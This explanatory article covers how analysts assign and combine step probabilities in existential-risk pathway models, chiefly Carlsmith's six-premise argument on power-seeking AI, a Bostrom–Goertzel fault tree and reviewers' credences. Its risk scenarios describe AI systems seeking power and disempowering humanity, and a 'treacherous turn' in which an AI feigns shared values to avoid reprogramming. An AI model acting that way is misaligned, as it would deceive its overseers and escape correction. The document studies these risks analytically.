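# Disagreement over step-by-step probabilities in existential risk pathway models

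## Pathway models and what it means to disagree about a step

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity's future could hold. None has happened, so analysts can't calculate its probability from past cases. Instead, they often build a pathway model, which breaks one way the catastrophe could happen into linked steps and assigns a probability to each. Researchers have built such models for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and, most fully, artificial intelligence. People who accept the same steps often give them very different probabilities, and because these probabilities are multiplied together, their totals can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

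The probabilities in these models are mostly credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number. It is roughly the odds at which that person would take either side of a bet on the claim. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different credences without either making an arithmetic mistake.

### Chains, routes and trees

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a chain short enough to work through by hand. It has three steps, all with a deadline of 2070:

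- A: it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them (65%).
- B: making such systems safe turns out to be much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (35%, if A has happened).
- C: the unsafe systems disempower humanity so thoroughly that the result is an existential catastrophe (20%, if A and B have happened).

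The chain rule of probability gives the chance of all three, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) = 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.046

Out of a thousand imagined futures, 650 contain the powerful systems, about 228 of those also contain the safety problem, and about 46 end in catastrophe.

Each factor after the first is a step probability, meaning the probability that a step happens given that all the earlier ones have. This condition is easy to forget. Someone with exactly these beliefs who is asked only "how likely is AI to disempower humanity by 2070?" should answer about 5% (leaving other routes aside). If she then enters that 5% as her third factor instead of 20%, her total drops to about 1%, because she has counted her doubts about A and B twice.

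The probability a person gives a step can also depend on what they have already assumed, so it can differ without any change of mind. In the longer version of his argument, Carlsmith gives step B 40% rather than 35% because he has already assumed strong incentives to build the systems. Without such incentives, he reasons, an unsafe system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. He gives the incentives an 80% probability, so his two figures for step B imply a probability of about 15% without them (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%).

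A chain in which every step must happen covers only one route to the outcome. If a second route also carries a 5% risk, the total is 10% when the two cannot both occur and 9.75% when they are independent. Engineers draw such structures as fault trees or event trees. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes. It has an AND gate where several causes must occur together and an OR gate where any one of them is enough. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as a false missile warning, and branches forward at each point where more than one outcome is possible. The probability of each path is the product of the probabilities along it.

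### The six-premise argument

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His worry is that AI systems may end up with objectives their designers did not intend ("misaligned" systems) and that, because power is useful for almost any objective, capable systems might try to take power from people and keep it. The report's main argument has six steps. Each has the 2070 deadline, and each one after the first is conditional on those before it.

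1. **It will become possible and financially feasible to build "APS" systems.** The letters stand for three properties. *Advanced* capability means that a system beats the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic *planning* means that it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. *Strategic* awareness means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the physical world. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is a planner in this sense but has no strategic awareness, since its models stop at the edge of the board. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar below "human-level AI" or superintelligence.

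2. **There will be strong incentives to build them.** Planning and strategic awareness look useful for many of the tasks people want done. The doubt is that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the same work.

3. **It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would but that look attractive to deploy anyway.** This is a claim about relative difficulty. Testing, liability and regulation could make unsafe systems unattractive; a system that successfully pretended to be safe could undo that.

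4. **Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways.** "High-impact" here means more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, with all such failures added together, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, so for this premise to hold, people must have responded to them inadequately.

5. **Some of this power-seeking will scale to the point of permanently disempowering more or less all of humanity.**

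6. **This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.**

In the table, the credences are Carlsmith's from 2021 and the other two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far hold | Chance that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 13% |
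| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The product is about 5%. On these numbers, the pathway ends at one of the first three premises in about 79% of futures, before misaligned systems have caused damage on the trillion-dollar scale.

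Carlsmith treated the figures as rough. When he used low-end and high-end values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Every future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies steps A, B and C, so the three-step total should be at least as high as the six-premise total, but it is lower (4.6% against 5.1%). The gap of half a percentage point is unimportant here, but it suggests that such credences are imprecise even when someone has spent a long time on them and tried to keep them consistent.

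In May 2022 he added a note that his total had risen above 10%. The note doesn't include new credences for the individual steps, so readers cannot tell which of his beliefs had changed. Doubling his credence in premise 3 to 80% would be enough to raise the total above 10%, but so would raising his credence in each of the first five premises by six to eleven points.

The figure has stayed there in his later writing. Carlsmith's *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (March 2023) quotes the conclusion of a condensed text, which puts the risk at "greater than 10%". This is a slightly different claim, since it concerns the chance that he lives to see humanity permanently and involuntarily disempowered by AI, and it doesn't mention 2070 or premise 6. He wrote the condensed text for *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in September 2025.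 That autumn, in a post about leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he said he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the median person at Anthropic.

### Four disagreements that look the same from outside

Suppose one analyst gives a step a probability of 80% and another gives it 30%. The gap may come from any of four sources, and only some of them are disagreements about what will happen.

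The simplest case is a real difference in *step probability*. Both analysts understand the step in the same way and accept its place in the chain, but they give it different probabilities. On Premise 5, for example, Carlsmith thinks the world might well respond effectively after a trillion dollars of damage, particularly if AI capabilities grow gradually and leave time for recalls, laws and treaties. Someone who expects capabilities to rise sharply within weeks will see less time for these responses and give the premise a higher probability. Evidence on the speed of progress, or on how governments handle the first serious incidents, could bring the two estimates closer.

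*Structural disagreement* is about which steps exist and how they connect. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has an appendix that compares Carlsmith's six premises with its own list of claims, and the two lists divide the subject differently. One claim on the review's list is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith has no premise for that, and the closest part of his argument is the strategic awareness he includes in his definition of an APS system. David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, states the whole argument in a single sentence, whose central claim is that artificial agents with a wide variety of goals will be motivated to seek power. That claim is not a numbered premise in Carlsmith's list, so a reader who doubts it would most naturally assign a low probability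 to premise 3, which will look like optimism about engineering.

Missing routes matter more for the total. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because some could happen even if one of his premises were false. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, deploy them by accident, or lose control to systems that don't meet the APS definition. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases. His argument excludes scenarios in which the wrong people gain too much power through AI. An analyst who thinks most of the danger comes from routes the model omits could agree with all six of his numbers and still be far more worried than he is.

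People can also disagree about a step because they interpret its *wording* differently. "Strong incentives" and "much harder" have no agreed threshold, and Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that people who disagree about a premise may not have the same thing in mind. He also uses "incentives" more broadly than many readers would guess. If people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer non-flammable ones. Likewise, premise 2 can be true when nobody wants an AI system that plans strategically, if the cheapest way to get useful work done produces one. A reader who takes the premise to mean that companies will want such systems for their own sake could assign it 40% where Carlsmith assigns 80%, even if they agree entirely about what will happen. Tighter definitions would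 help, though he warns that very precise ones can also exclude scenarios that ought to count.

The last source of disagreement is *values*, and it arises mainly in premise 6. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in treating an existential catastrophe as, loosely, a drastic reduction in the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Whether permanent disempowerment counts as one depends partly on facts, such as what the AI systems would go on to do and whether they would be conscious, and partly on what makes a future good. *Summary existential risk from power seeking AI* points out that Ord counts as "humanity" whatever descendants people become or create. If misaligned AI systems qualify and they build something worthwhile, disempowerment might not be comparable to extinction. Some people also expect any sufficiently intelligent agent to arrive at the right values,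 which Carlsmith thinks is a bad reason for optimism. He does not claim that humans have a right to rule over AI for ever, and he allows that sharing power might eventually be right, as long as people choose it knowingly.

Lowering premise 6 from 95% to 50% reduces the total from 5.1% to 2.7%. Two people who assign these different probabilities could agree about every event between now and 2070, and no forecasting record would distinguish between them. This is a reason to be careful when comparing totals, since they include an ethical judgement that a reader who sees only the final figure cannot remove.

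### Why analysts publish the steps

Public discussion of AI risk mostly uses single figures, usually p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios adds that there is no scientific way to determine those odds. Assigning a credence to each step does not solve this problem, because it replaces one guess with several. Some critics also argue that splitting a claim into many steps lowers the overall estimate.

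Carlsmith's case for publishing his step probabilities is fairly modest. He thinks that rough numbers communicate his views better than phrases like "significant risk", and that they make disagreement more productive. Given the six steps rather than only the 5% total, a critic can accept five of the numbers and dispute the sixth, or replace one and recalculate the total, as Carlsmith invites readers to do with his timelines. For example, someone who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 but otherwise agrees with him gets 7.9%. He also points out that forecasting the conclusion directly has its own problem, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

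In 2025, Carlsmith recalled an early meeting about the purpose of his team at Open Philanthropy. The team agreed to aim for reasoning about AI that a thoughtful outsider could follow without trusting the organisation's staff or advisers, and then either accept or show where it went wrong.

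## How differences at single steps combine into differences in total risk

Suppose one analyst gives each of six steps a probability of 80% and another gives each of them 50%. Multiplying the steps gives the first analyst a total of 26% and the second 1.6%. They differ by only 30 percentage points at each step, but one total is about seventeen times the other. Gaps of ordinary size compound like this whenever the same analyst gives the higher probability at each step. Two analysts' totals will differ by a factor of a hundred after six steps if one's probability is about 2.2 times the other's at each step, such as 80% against 37%.

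### The log share

Real analysts differ by a lot on some steps and hardly at all on others, so it helps to know how much of the final gap comes from each step. Call the analysts A and B. Each total is a product, so the ratio of the totals is the product of the ratios at the steps:

P_A / P_B = (p_A1 / p_B1) × (p_A2 / p_B2) × … × (p_An / p_Bn)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(P_A / P_B) = ln(p_A1 / p_B1) + ln(p_A2 / p_B2) + … + ln(p_An / p_Bn)

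A step's log share is its term divided by the sum of all the terms. In the example above, every term is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, so each of the six steps has a log share of one sixth.

How much a disagreement at one step changes total risk depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not the gap in percentage points. Suppose A gives one step 90% and another 10%, while B gives them 50% and 2%. The gap is 40 points at the first step and 8 at the second, but the second step contributes more to the difference between their totals. A's probability is five times B's at that step and only 1.8 times B's at the first, so the second step accounts for 73% of the difference on a log scale.

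Gaps in opposite directions cancel. If A gives two steps 90% and 30%, and B gives them 30% and 90%, both arrive at a total of 27%. Comparing only the totals would hide this disagreement, but if the first step happened, A would put the remaining risk at 30% and B at 90%. The log share is undefined here because the terms (+1.10 and −1.10) sum to zero. When two totals are nearly equal, the shares become very large and take opposite signs, so it is clearer to report the terms themselves.

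The measure also works better for small risks than for large ones. If one analyst puts the total risk at 90% and another puts it at 99%, the ratio between their totals is only 1.1, although the second analyst thinks survival is ten times less likely than the first does.

### Bostrom and Goertzel in one fault tree

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI far more capable than people would be hard to make safe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disputed several of Bostrom's core arguments in papers from 2015 and 2016. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy took three of these disagreements and attached each to one condition in a fault tree.

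The tree has six conditions, and catastrophe requires all of them:

- An AI that improves itself to the point of superintelligence is possible.
- Somebody builds the "seed" AI that starts the process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
- Humans fail to give it safe goals.
- It fails to give itself safe goals.
- No other agent deters it from acting on the unsafe ones.

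The dispute didn't touch the first, second and last conditions, so the authors set those to 1.

On containment, Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people would notice in time that an AI had the wrong values. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn". A weak AI behaves well because it can do little else. A somewhat smarter one realises that people would reprogram it if they knew its values differed from what they want, so it pretends to share their values. Once it is strong enough, it stops pretending. Goertzel doubts the middle stage, because an AI still less intelligent than people would have to deceive them consistently, and "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". He expects it to do something visibly wrong before it has learned which behaviour people object to, let alone how to fake good behaviour. Baum and colleagues named this view the "sordid stumble". They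 gave containment failure a probability of 0.6 on Bostrom's view and 0.5 on Goertzel's. They kept the gap small because containment depends not only on spotting bad values but also on how fast the AI improves and what barriers surround it.

The next dispute is about how hard it is to give an AI good values in the first place. Bostrom points out that a goal such as calculating the digits of pi is much easier to specify than anything like human values, which suggests that builders will tend to give an AI the wrong goals even when they try hard. Goertzel, drawing on work by Kaj Sotala, accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but argues that AI systems keep getting better at learning complicated things and may come to learn human values too. The paper assigns a probability of 0.9 to human failure at this step on Bostrom's view and 0.4 on Goertzel's.

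If humans fail, the AI might still arrive at acceptable values by itself. Bostrom thinks this unlikely because an agent has a reason to preserve its current goals, since a future self with different goals would not pursue them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds will converge on the same few abstract values, such as joy, growth and choice, but he concedes that these could be compatible with much that people today would find abhorrent. For the probability that the AI fails to reach acceptable values by itself, the model uses 0.95 to represent Bostrom's view and 0.5 to represent Goertzel's.

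In the table, the two columns of probabilities come from Baum and colleagues and the rest is arithmetic.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Ratio | Log of ratio | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 11% |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.25 | 0.81 | 50% |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.64 | 39% |
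| Total | 0.51 | 0.10 | 5.13 | 1.64 | 100% |

Half of the fivefold gap in estimated total risk comes from disagreement over whether people can give an AI good values. Disagreement over the treacherous turn, probably the most vivid idea in the dispute, accounts for about a ninth.

Contributions measured in percentage points depend on the order in which the estimates are replaced. If we start from Bostrom's 51% and replace his numbers with Goertzel's one at a time, changing the "humans fail" figure first lowers the total by 28.5 points, while changing it last lowers it by only 12.5. In either order, the change divides the total by 2.25, so the logarithmic measure is better for measuring contributions.

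These shares are much less solid than they look in the table. Goertzel commented on a draft, but the numbers are the authors' reading of each man's arguments, and the authors say they chose them with little effort and mainly for illustration. For containment, they proposed a ten-point gap and then picked 0.6 and 0.5, noting that other levels were possible. With 0.2 and 0.1, the gap would have been the same, but the log share of containment would have risen from 11% to 32%.

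Setting the other three conditions to 1 distorts the totals more than the comparison between the experts. Baum and colleagues think it far from certain that anyone will build a seed AI, and they say their overall estimate is probably too high for that reason. If both experts gave that condition a probability of 0.2, the totals would fall to about 10% and 2%, but the ratio and the log shares would stay the same. The ratio and shares would change only if the experts gave it different probabilities, a possibility the paper doesn't examine.

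The step values also help to explain a disagreement about policy. Bostrom has favoured isolating the scientists on a single international project, whereas Goertzel thinks an AI is less likely to go wrong if it has plenty of contact with people while it develops. Baum and colleagues observe that strict confinement could make containment failure less likely and, by cutting the AI off from examples of human values, make bad goals more likely. Suppose that it halves the first probability. On Bostrom's numbers the second is already 0.9 and has little room to rise, so confinement reduces the total to 0.29 at worst. On Goertzel's numbers, a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 would cancel the whole benefit. (The halving and the doubling are invented for this example. The authors didn't estimate either effect.)

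### Averaging the steps or averaging the totals

A reader who finds both men credible may want a single number. Combining several people's probabilities is called pooling, and with a chain of steps there are two natural places to do it. One can average the two experts at every step and multiply the results:

0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725 ≈ 0.26

Or one can multiply first and average the two totals:

(0.513 + 0.10) / 2 ≈ 0.31

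Both methods give the experts equal weight, but they make different assumptions about whether an expert who is right at one step is right at the others. Averaging the totals assumes that one expert is right at every step. Averaging the steps also allows for one expert being right at some steps and the other at the rest. With three steps and two experts there are eight combinations, such as Bostrom on containment and Goertzel on the other two, and each gets an eighth of the weight. The two combinations in which one expert is right throughout therefore get only a quarter between them. Here that lowers the combined estimate, because Bostrom is higher at every step and the mixed combinations average less than the midpoint between his total of 0.51 and Goertzel's 0.10. When each expert is higher on a different step, averaging the steps gives the higher estimate. For the pair who both arrived at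 27% above, it gives 36%.

Someone who starts out undecided between two complete sets of step probabilities should change her mind as the steps occur. Bostrom gives containment failure a slightly higher probability than Goertzel does, so if containment fails, her weight on Bostrom should rise from 50% to about 55%. If humans then also fail to give the AI safe goals, it should rise to 73%. Using these updated weights at each step gives 0.31 again. Averaging step by step with fixed weights ignores this updating.

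Weighting the experts separately at each step is reasonable when the steps draw on separate kinds of evidence. An expert could easily be right about whether a mediocre AI can keep up a lie and wrong about whether superintelligent minds converge on the same values, since the two questions have no obvious connection. Baum and colleagues took this view. They put 90% of their weight on Goertzel for containment, 70% on Goertzel for human-given goals and 90% on Bostrom for the AI's own goals, which produced a total of about 0.25. Averaging the experts' totals can't express a split judgement like this. It makes more sense when each expert's numbers come from one underlying view of the subject, because a mistake at the first step is then a reason to distrust the rest.

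The log shares show which of these weights matter. For containment, the authors reasoned that the AI systems of 2017 could recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. Reversing the weights at this step, so that Bostrom gets 90%, raises their total only from 25% to 29%. Reversing the milder 70–30 split on human-given goals raises it to 35%.

Splitting the weight between only two experts also has a limitation, which the authors acknowledge. Both experts could be wrong, and allowing for other positions could move the total to almost any value.

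### When the steps share a cause

The question about pooling is about correlation between the steps, which can change the total risk by more than most disputes about single steps. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that this affects every step in a six-step chain. Each step has a probability of 20% if making AI safe is easy and 80% if it is hard.

Suppose each of the six steps has a probability of 80% in the hard case and 20% in the easy case, and the two cases are equally likely. The total risk is 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26%, in the hard case and practically zero in the easy case, which averages to 13%. Multiplying the average probability of each step, 50%, gives only 1.6%. This understates the total more than eightfold because it ignores that the steps' probabilities rise and fall together.

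Correlation can also lower a total. With two steps, the total is 25% if they are independent and 34% if a shared fact makes both likely or both unlikely. If that fact instead made one step likely and the other unlikely, the total would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, whether the fact was true or false.

A chain of properly conditional probabilities already accounts for all this and needs no further correction. If the first step happens, the hard case becomes more likely, so the probability of the second step should be 68% rather than 50%. The third should then be 76%, the fourth 79%, and the last two about 80% each. Multiplying all six gives the correct total of 13%. The error comes from estimating each step without updating on the earlier ones. Two analysts with identical beliefs about AI could therefore report totals of 13% and 1.6% because only one of them updated. Their log shares would show growing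 gaps at the later steps, which a reader could easily mistake for disagreement about those steps.

### Distributions in place of single numbers

Analysts who are unsure of a step's probability sometimes give it a range of values instead of one. They then draw a value at random for each step, multiply the values together, and repeat this thousands of times to get a distribution of estimates of total risk.

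*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) applies this approach to the question of why people see no sign of alien civilisations. Its toy example multiplies a string of factors, each with a best guess of 0.1, to get one in a billion. It then lets each factor fall anywhere between 0 and 0.2 with equal probability. Each factor still averages 0.1 and the average product is still one in a billion, but half of all products now fall below roughly an eleventh of that average (arithmetic, for nine factors), because a few large products keep the average up. An empty galaxy looked almost impossible under the best guesses but becomes quite plausible with these ranges.

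The same thing happens in the six-step chain if each step is independently 20% or 80% with equal chance. The average total is 1.6%, the same as if every step were 50%, but about two thirds of the draws give 0.4% or less, while one in 64 gives 26%. High draws don't cancel out low ones when the steps are multiplied. For example, after four steps at 60% and one at 10%, the running total is about 1.3%, and even a final step at 100% cannot raise it.

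Alex Bates applied the method to Carlsmith's six-premise structure in *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022). Bates, who has a background in health economics and posted the essay online as Froolow, wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in a similar contest at Open Philanthropy. Schukraft cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries.

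The data came from a survey of 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where people discuss AI risk. Fourteen called themselves experts, fully or marginally. To fit the questions to the contest, Bates dropped the 2070 deadline, took the invention of advanced AI as given and added a step to exclude cases where someone deliberately orders an AI to wipe out humanity. For each of 5,000 simulated totals, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers, so a single total might combine the answers of six different people.

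Multiplying the typical answers to the separate questions gives 18.7%, while the headline figure from the simulation was 1.6%. Slightly more than half of the simulated totals were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, but that if we don't, the risk is much higher than people expect.

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from a choice of averages. Both figures use the geometric mean of odds. To find it, one converts each of n probabilities p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. This method gives very small probabilities far more weight than an ordinary average does. In reply to a reader, Bates calculated that the ordinary averages of the survey answers multiply to 9.74%. The ordinary average of the 5,000 simulated totals was 9.65%. When the draws are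 independent, these two figures must be equal, apart from sampling noise and some missing answers. Replacing single numbers with distributions therefore did not change the expected risk. Using the ordinary average at the steps instead of the geometric mean of odds lowers the total from 18.7% to 9.7%, and using the geometric mean of odds for the simulated totals instead of the ordinary average lowers it to 1.6%.

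Several readers objected to the 1.6%, and one gave this example. You win a bet if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you have no idea which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so the fair price of the bet is based on the average, 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and anyone who used it would turn down good bets. Bates still weakly preferred the geometric mean, which has serious defenders as a way to pool different people's forecasts. But the simulated totals are not forecasts that anyone made, and the objectors seem to be right about fair odds.

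Another reader objected to the assumption that the steps are independent. People who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others, and drawing each answer from a different person removes this correlation. If one respondent gives each of six steps 10% and another gives each 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Averaging at each step before multiplying gives 2.6%, and the geometric mean of the odds on their totals gives 0.4%.

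Bates tested how much the shuffling mattered by multiplying each respondent's own answers together instead. The ordinary average of the totals rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. So the shuffling had removed nearly half of the expected risk. Bates thought an effect of this size was tolerable when the uncertainty already spans a factor of ten or more. But it changes the expected risk more than settling many of the disputes about a single step probably would.

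Whether to keep the correlation depends on why it exists. If respondents' answers move together because the same facts about AI affect several steps, as in the easy-or-hard example, shuffling throws away information. But shuffling might remove a bias if some people are pessimistic by temperament and give higher probabilities at every step. The survey can't separate these explanations.

The result also depended on the most extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%, largely because this removed a few very small answers. It is hard to know whether the people who gave those answers had thought carefully about a one-in-a-hundred chance or were just expressing strong doubt.

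The best argument for using distributions is that they can change which action makes sense, even when the average risk is about the same. Bates compares the problem to buying a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If every house in the street carries that risk, it makes sense to buy good insurance. But if an incompetent electrician wired about one house in five, and those houses have a 50% chance of fire while the rest have 1%, the buyer should first find out who wired the house. For AI, Bates thought the most useful thing to find out was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. Low estimates of the chance that containment would fail distinguished low totals from high ones more than answers on any other step. This was also the only step on which self-described experts and the full sample clearly differed. The experts put the chance of failure at about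 three in four, and the full sample put it at about one in two.

This argument needs a distribution over ways the world might be, but the survey provides a distribution over people. One respondent might answer 50% because he thinks the outcome depends on luck that nobody can know in advance. Another might answer 50% because she thinks the problem is either almost certainly solvable or almost certainly not, and can't tell which. Research could move her estimate to 1% or 99% but would not change his. Since each gave a single number, the simulation treats them as identical, and if every respondent were like her, it would produce no spread.

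## Twelve expert reviews of one six-step argument

Bates's survey recorded people's numbers without their reasons, but a smaller set of answers to Carlsmith's original premises includes both. In 2021, Open Philanthropy invited people to review a draft of his report and asked for their credence in each of the six premises and their objections. Twelve reviewers let Carlsmith publish their answers. Their estimates of the total risk range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of nearly four million.

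### The reviewers and their numbers

The group included academic philosophers (among them Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad), researchers who work on AI risk (among them Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares) and a forecaster, Eli Lifland. The other named reviewers were David Wallace and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist reviewed the argument anonymously. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format.

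Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers rather than sampling them from a wider population of experts. The median of their twelve totals is a little under 3% and the mean is about 17%, but inviting two or three different people could have changed either figure a lot. The reviews are much more useful for learning why informed people disagree than for learning what experts in general believe.

Open Philanthropy's form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, included the earlier premises in each question, so the answers are meant to be probabilities conditional on those premises. The form also reprinted Carlsmith's own six numbers, and the reviewers had just read his long report defending them, which probably moved some answers closer to his. Aschenbrenner (2021) took three of his six numbers from Carlsmith, and four of the eleven people who answered the question on incentives gave Carlsmith's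 figure of 80%.

The credences below come from the table in Carlsmith (2021), *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The products are arithmetic.

| Reviewer | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares (different conditions) | 85% | none | 95%, given premise 1 only | 95% for all that remains | – | – | 77% | >77% |
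| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, for reference* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
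| Wallace (incomplete) | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7%, five steps | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 (incomplete) | >99% | 50% | none | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The estimates from Soares, Wallace and the second anonymous reviewer can't be compared step by step with the others. Soares gave 95% to something like premise 3 without assuming strong incentives, then a single 95% for all the remaining steps to catastrophe. Wallace gave no number for premise 6. The second anonymous reviewer skipped premise 3 and may have misread premise 6, since their answer to it implies that permanently disempowering humanity would almost never be a catastrophe.

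Kokotajlo's row is complete, but his credences multiply to about 44%, while he put the total at 65%. Reviewers were asked for the probability of scenarios in which all six premises hold, so the two figures ought to match. With 77% on timelines, his other five credences would have to average about 97% to produce 65%, and four of them are lower than that. He worried that multiplying probabilities over many steps gives too low an answer, and presumably trusted his overall judgement more than the product.

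The estimates also date from different times. Carlsmith published ten of the reviews in December 2021, Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. Carlsmith's own row gives his estimates from before he raised his total above 10%. Aschenbrenner's answers record his views of about July 2021, when he gave APS systems a 25% chance of becoming feasible by 2070. But in 2024 he published a series of essays arguing that human-level AI was plausible by 2027. Replacing his 25% with 90% would raise his total from 0.5% to 1.9% if his other answers stayed the same. They might not, because his optimism about the later steps depended partly on having plenty of time.

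### Which steps separate the reviewers

Thorstad's estimates at two steps are so low that they would dominate any comparison, so it helps to set his row aside at first. Across the other eight complete rows, the highest estimate is about twice the lowest for incentives and for catastrophe, nearly four times for timelines, about five times for alignment difficulty and for disempowerment, and nine times for high-impact failures. That last ratio is so large only because the first anonymous reviewer gave 10%.

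The log share gives more detail for any two people by dividing the gap between their totals among the steps. The next table applies it to two pairs, and every figure is calculated from the reviewers' credences. The table uses Kokotajlo's product of 44% because his stated 65% can't be divided among the steps.

| Step | Kokotajlo ÷ Garfinkel | Log share | Lifland ÷ Aschenbrenner | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
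| Timelines | 2.6 | 20% | 2.6 | 24% |
| Incentives | 1.1 | 3% | 1.1 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 5.0 | 34% | 1.9 | 16% |
| High-impact failures | 1.8 | 13% | 1.4 | 8% |
| Disempowerment | 3.2 | 25% | 4.0 | 34% |
| Catastrophe | 1.3 | 6% | 1.9 | 16% |
| Total | 108 | | 58 | |

(The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

Kokotajlo and Garfinkel differ most over whether safe systems will be much harder to build (premise 3), which Garfinkel also named as his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. Lifland and Aschenbrenner differ most over whether people could stop misaligned systems after the first serious damage.

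These rankings depend on how Carlsmith divided his argument into steps. Garfinkel found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately. A pandemic, a financial crash or a policy that slows economic growth could each cause a trillion dollars of damage, and each would call for a different estimate of the chance of disempowerment. He would have preferred to skip premise 4 and estimate disempowerment directly. Merged into one step, premises 4 and 5 account for 37% of the gap between Garfinkel and Kokotajlo, slightly more than alignment difficulty.

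Aschenbrenner had a similar problem with premises 5 and 6. His 20% for disempowerment mostly leaves out cases in which AI systems take over and the result is tolerable. He noted that including them would have raised that number and lowered his 50% for catastrophe. The safest comparison with Lifland therefore combines the two premises. Lifland gives them a combined 76% and Aschenbrenner gives them 10%, which accounts for half the gap between the two reviewers.

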